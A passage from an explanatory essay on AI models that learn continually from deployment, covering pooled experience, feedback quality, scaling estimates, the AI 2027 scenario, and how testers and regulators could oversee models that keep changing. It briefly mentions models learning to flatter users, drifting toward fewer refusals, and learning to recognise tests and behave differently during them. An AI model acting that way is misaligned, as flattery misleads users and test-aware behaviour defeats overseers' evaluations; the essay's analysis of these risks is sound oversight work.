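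Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions, or to withhold their best models from customers who refuse. Some programming products already offer such deals. Pools of training sessions could therefore grow well beyond one firm, though probably more slowly in law and medicine than in programming.

### Whether the feedback is good enough

The copies also need to know what they did well. With this many copies, independent mistakes in feedback mostly cancel out. If each report on an action is right 60% of the time, the majority of 100 independent reports is right about 97% of the time. But adding reports doesn't correct a mistake that they share. The GPT-4o update showed on a smaller scale that a model can learn to flatter from users who enjoy it, and ten thousand copies learning from such users will learn to flatter sooner.

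Greenblatt thinks people learn at work partly by judging their own results, and that AI could do the same through reinforcement learning. He says models judge their own work less reliably than people do, especially when training rewards them for a favourable judgement, and learn less from each example. He thinks both are differences of degree that are already shrinking.

The second weakness could cancel most of the benefit of pooling. One defender of fast progress, replying to Patel, supposes that AI might need 1,000 times as much data as a person. In that case, a week's 400,000 hours of pooled experience would teach it as much as a person learns in 400 hours, or ten working weeks, so it would still learn ten times as fast as one employee. In his June essay, Patel puts the gap in training at a factor of a million, which would reduce the week's experience to the equivalent of 24 minutes. Neither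 figure measures learning on the job, but the difference between them affects the result far more than doubling the number of copies from 10,000 to 20,000 would.

At the other extreme, if AI learned as much per example as the best human learners, with no more computation, existing chips would be enough to make it vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt calculates that a human lifetime of learning takes about $3\times10^{23}$ operations, and he expected training runs to reach $10^{27}$ soon, which is over 3,000 lifetimes. He therefore expects AI to automate AI research before it learns that efficiently.

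### One gain, faster growth or better specialists

Learning on the job could raise capability once, permanently speed up its growth, or improve models only in the particular jobs they do. Even if copies of a model successfully pool what they learn, the result might be only a one-time gain. Suppose a model's error rate falls with its total experience $H$ as $H^{-0.1}$, the same exponent as in the earlier loss example, and the number of copies stays constant. Errors then fall by a third between the end of the first week and the end of the first year, by 7% in the second year, and by 4% in the third. The declines shrink because each year adds a smaller proportion to the model's total experience.

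Patel suggested in December 2025 that learning from deployment might follow a power law. If so, experience would have to grow exponentially to keep errors falling at a steady rate. For example, errors might fall by 10% every year if total experience tripled every year. Experience could keep growing that fast for as long as more customers kept using AI for more kinds of work.

Growth could also stay high if better models attracted more users, whose work improved the models further. In an August 2026 essay, Patel predicts this and says companies would have to release their best models sooner to keep up. A laboratory that held a model back for four months, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos, would fall behind a rival that was learning from customers. Eight months earlier Patel was more sceptical, and the evidence so far supports that earlier view. He noted then that similar advantages,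 such as data from chatbot users, had done little to reduce competition, and he expected rivals to copy any early success.

For now, the clearest gains are in particular jobs. Inc. Russia reports that Harvey and Rogo use Trajectory's system to train models in the details of contract analysis and company valuation. Mint's article also describes research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a one-billion-weight model wrote its own training notes and updated its weights from them. Its success rate on one kind of puzzle rose from zero to over 70%.

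Costs favour specialisation too, at least for large customers. Patel calculates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 runs most efficiently on its chips when more than 2,400 conversations share the same weights. A large firm could have that much traffic, but one person with a private copy might get less than a hundredth of the efficiency. Small LoRA additions would reduce this problem.

A company could find out which outcome it was getting by freezing one copy of a model, letting another learn from use, and testing both every month. The frozen copy should have the best available notes and tools, or the company would credit the updated weights with gains that a harness could provide.

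| Outcome | Learning copy on its users' work | Learning copy on unrelated work | Growth after the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time gain | ahead of the frozen copy | ahead of the frozen copy | returns to the old rate |
| Lasting increase | further ahead each month | further ahead each month | stays above the old rate |
| Gains in particular jobs | ahead of the frozen copy | no better, or worse | may continue within the job |

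Observers would be able to tell within the first few months whether the gains were general or specialised. Telling a one-time gain from a lasting increase in pace would take longer, since both begin with fast improvement. Comparing companies would help, because if deployment drives improvement, the systems of companies with many users should improve faster than those of equally well-funded companies with few.

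### The model that never finishes training

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, assumes a lasting increase. Its fictional company has a model that never finishes training, because developers update its weights every day. In a comment on Patel's first essay, one of the scenario's authors explains that developers start by adding a fine-tuning run every week and later do so every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. A better method replaces this clumsy one in the middle of 2027.

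In the scenario, AI speeds up research first, and faster research then produces the better method. Patel found this order implausible in December 2025, because the automated researchers would have to solve a very hard problem without learning abilities that children have. A commenter replied that these researchers need only do ordinary research faster, and that if the solution is 5 to 15 years away at the normal pace, they might find it in one to three.

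That would require research to go about five times as fast. METR estimated a doubling at Anthropic, which would shorten 5 to 15 years only to 2.5 to 7.5 years. The scenario's dates therefore depend on a much larger acceleration than anyone has measured. The commenter still expects something like the scenario to happen, but later.

Patel has moved closer to this view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he expects superintelligence by 2030, through AI that improves its successors. He still thinks current models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities. He appears to have changed his mind mainly about whether AI research has to wait for those abilities.

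### Testing a model that keeps changing

A test result applies to the version tested. Developers of a constantly changing model could still save a copy each day and test it, but the result would soon be out of date. A graph of capability would need a series of dated measurements for each model instead of one point per release.

How long a test result stays useful depends on whether changes to the model partly cancel or accumulate. Suppose each daily update changes the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses by 0.2 percentage points. If the changes go up and down at random, the rate has typically moved by $0.2\sqrt{n}$ points after $n$ days, so it takes about 100 days to move by two points. If every change goes the same way, it takes ten days. A single test can't distinguish these cases, so testers have to repeat it.

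According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a model that learns from users' satisfaction may gradually refuse less, even if no one attacks it. Users sometimes object to refusals, and many of them have a legitimate purpose. The model could also pick up dangerous knowledge from honest security researchers, or learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. Developers can limit the last problem by testing a separate copy and discarding what it learns, but users who probe the model could still teach it what a test looks like.

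Testing gets even harder if every customer has a different version. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of copies, testers would need to examine about 300 of them, even if their test never missed the fault.

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), an article by a Georgetown law professor for the legal site Lawfare, examines how learning on the job would affect regulation. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 use training computation to decide which models need closer attention, but that figure becomes a worse guide if a model gains abilities after release. Responsibility also becomes less clear. Suppose a developer trains a model not to discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent's daily use unintentionally makes it discriminate again. The insurance agent caused the change but probably knows the least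 about how to prevent it.

The Oxford researchers suggest limiting how far a model may drift before new tests, logging what it learns, and keeping the parts that hold its safety training separate from the parts that change. They also want regulators to monitor models continuously and evaluators to report how long their results remain valid. A limit on drift would have to apply to behaviour, because small changes to weights can have large effects, as in the self-editing experiment described earlier. Separating safety training from the parts that change is much harder than keeping logs, because safety training and other abilities currently share the same weights.

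They also suggest inspecting the model's internal workings after every update. If researchers knew which 50 internal features made a model refuse dangerous requests, they could check those features directly instead of trying thousands of prompts. But current methods for finding such features assume that the model stays fixed.

Patel would replace tests before release with monthly or quarterly inspections. In the refusal example, three months of random changes would move the rate by about two points, which might be acceptable with quarterly inspections, but three months of changes in the same direction would move it by 18 points. Running short automatic tests after every update, and a full evaluation whenever they show a worrying change, would be safer than inspecting on a fixed schedule.

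All of this is easier if the developer runs the model on its own computers, where it can keep logs and withdraw a bad update. Wilf-Townsend notes that customers may instead run models that keep changing on their own machines. Regulators would then have to monitor individual users, which would intrude on their privacy, or restrict in advance how developers allow their models to learn.
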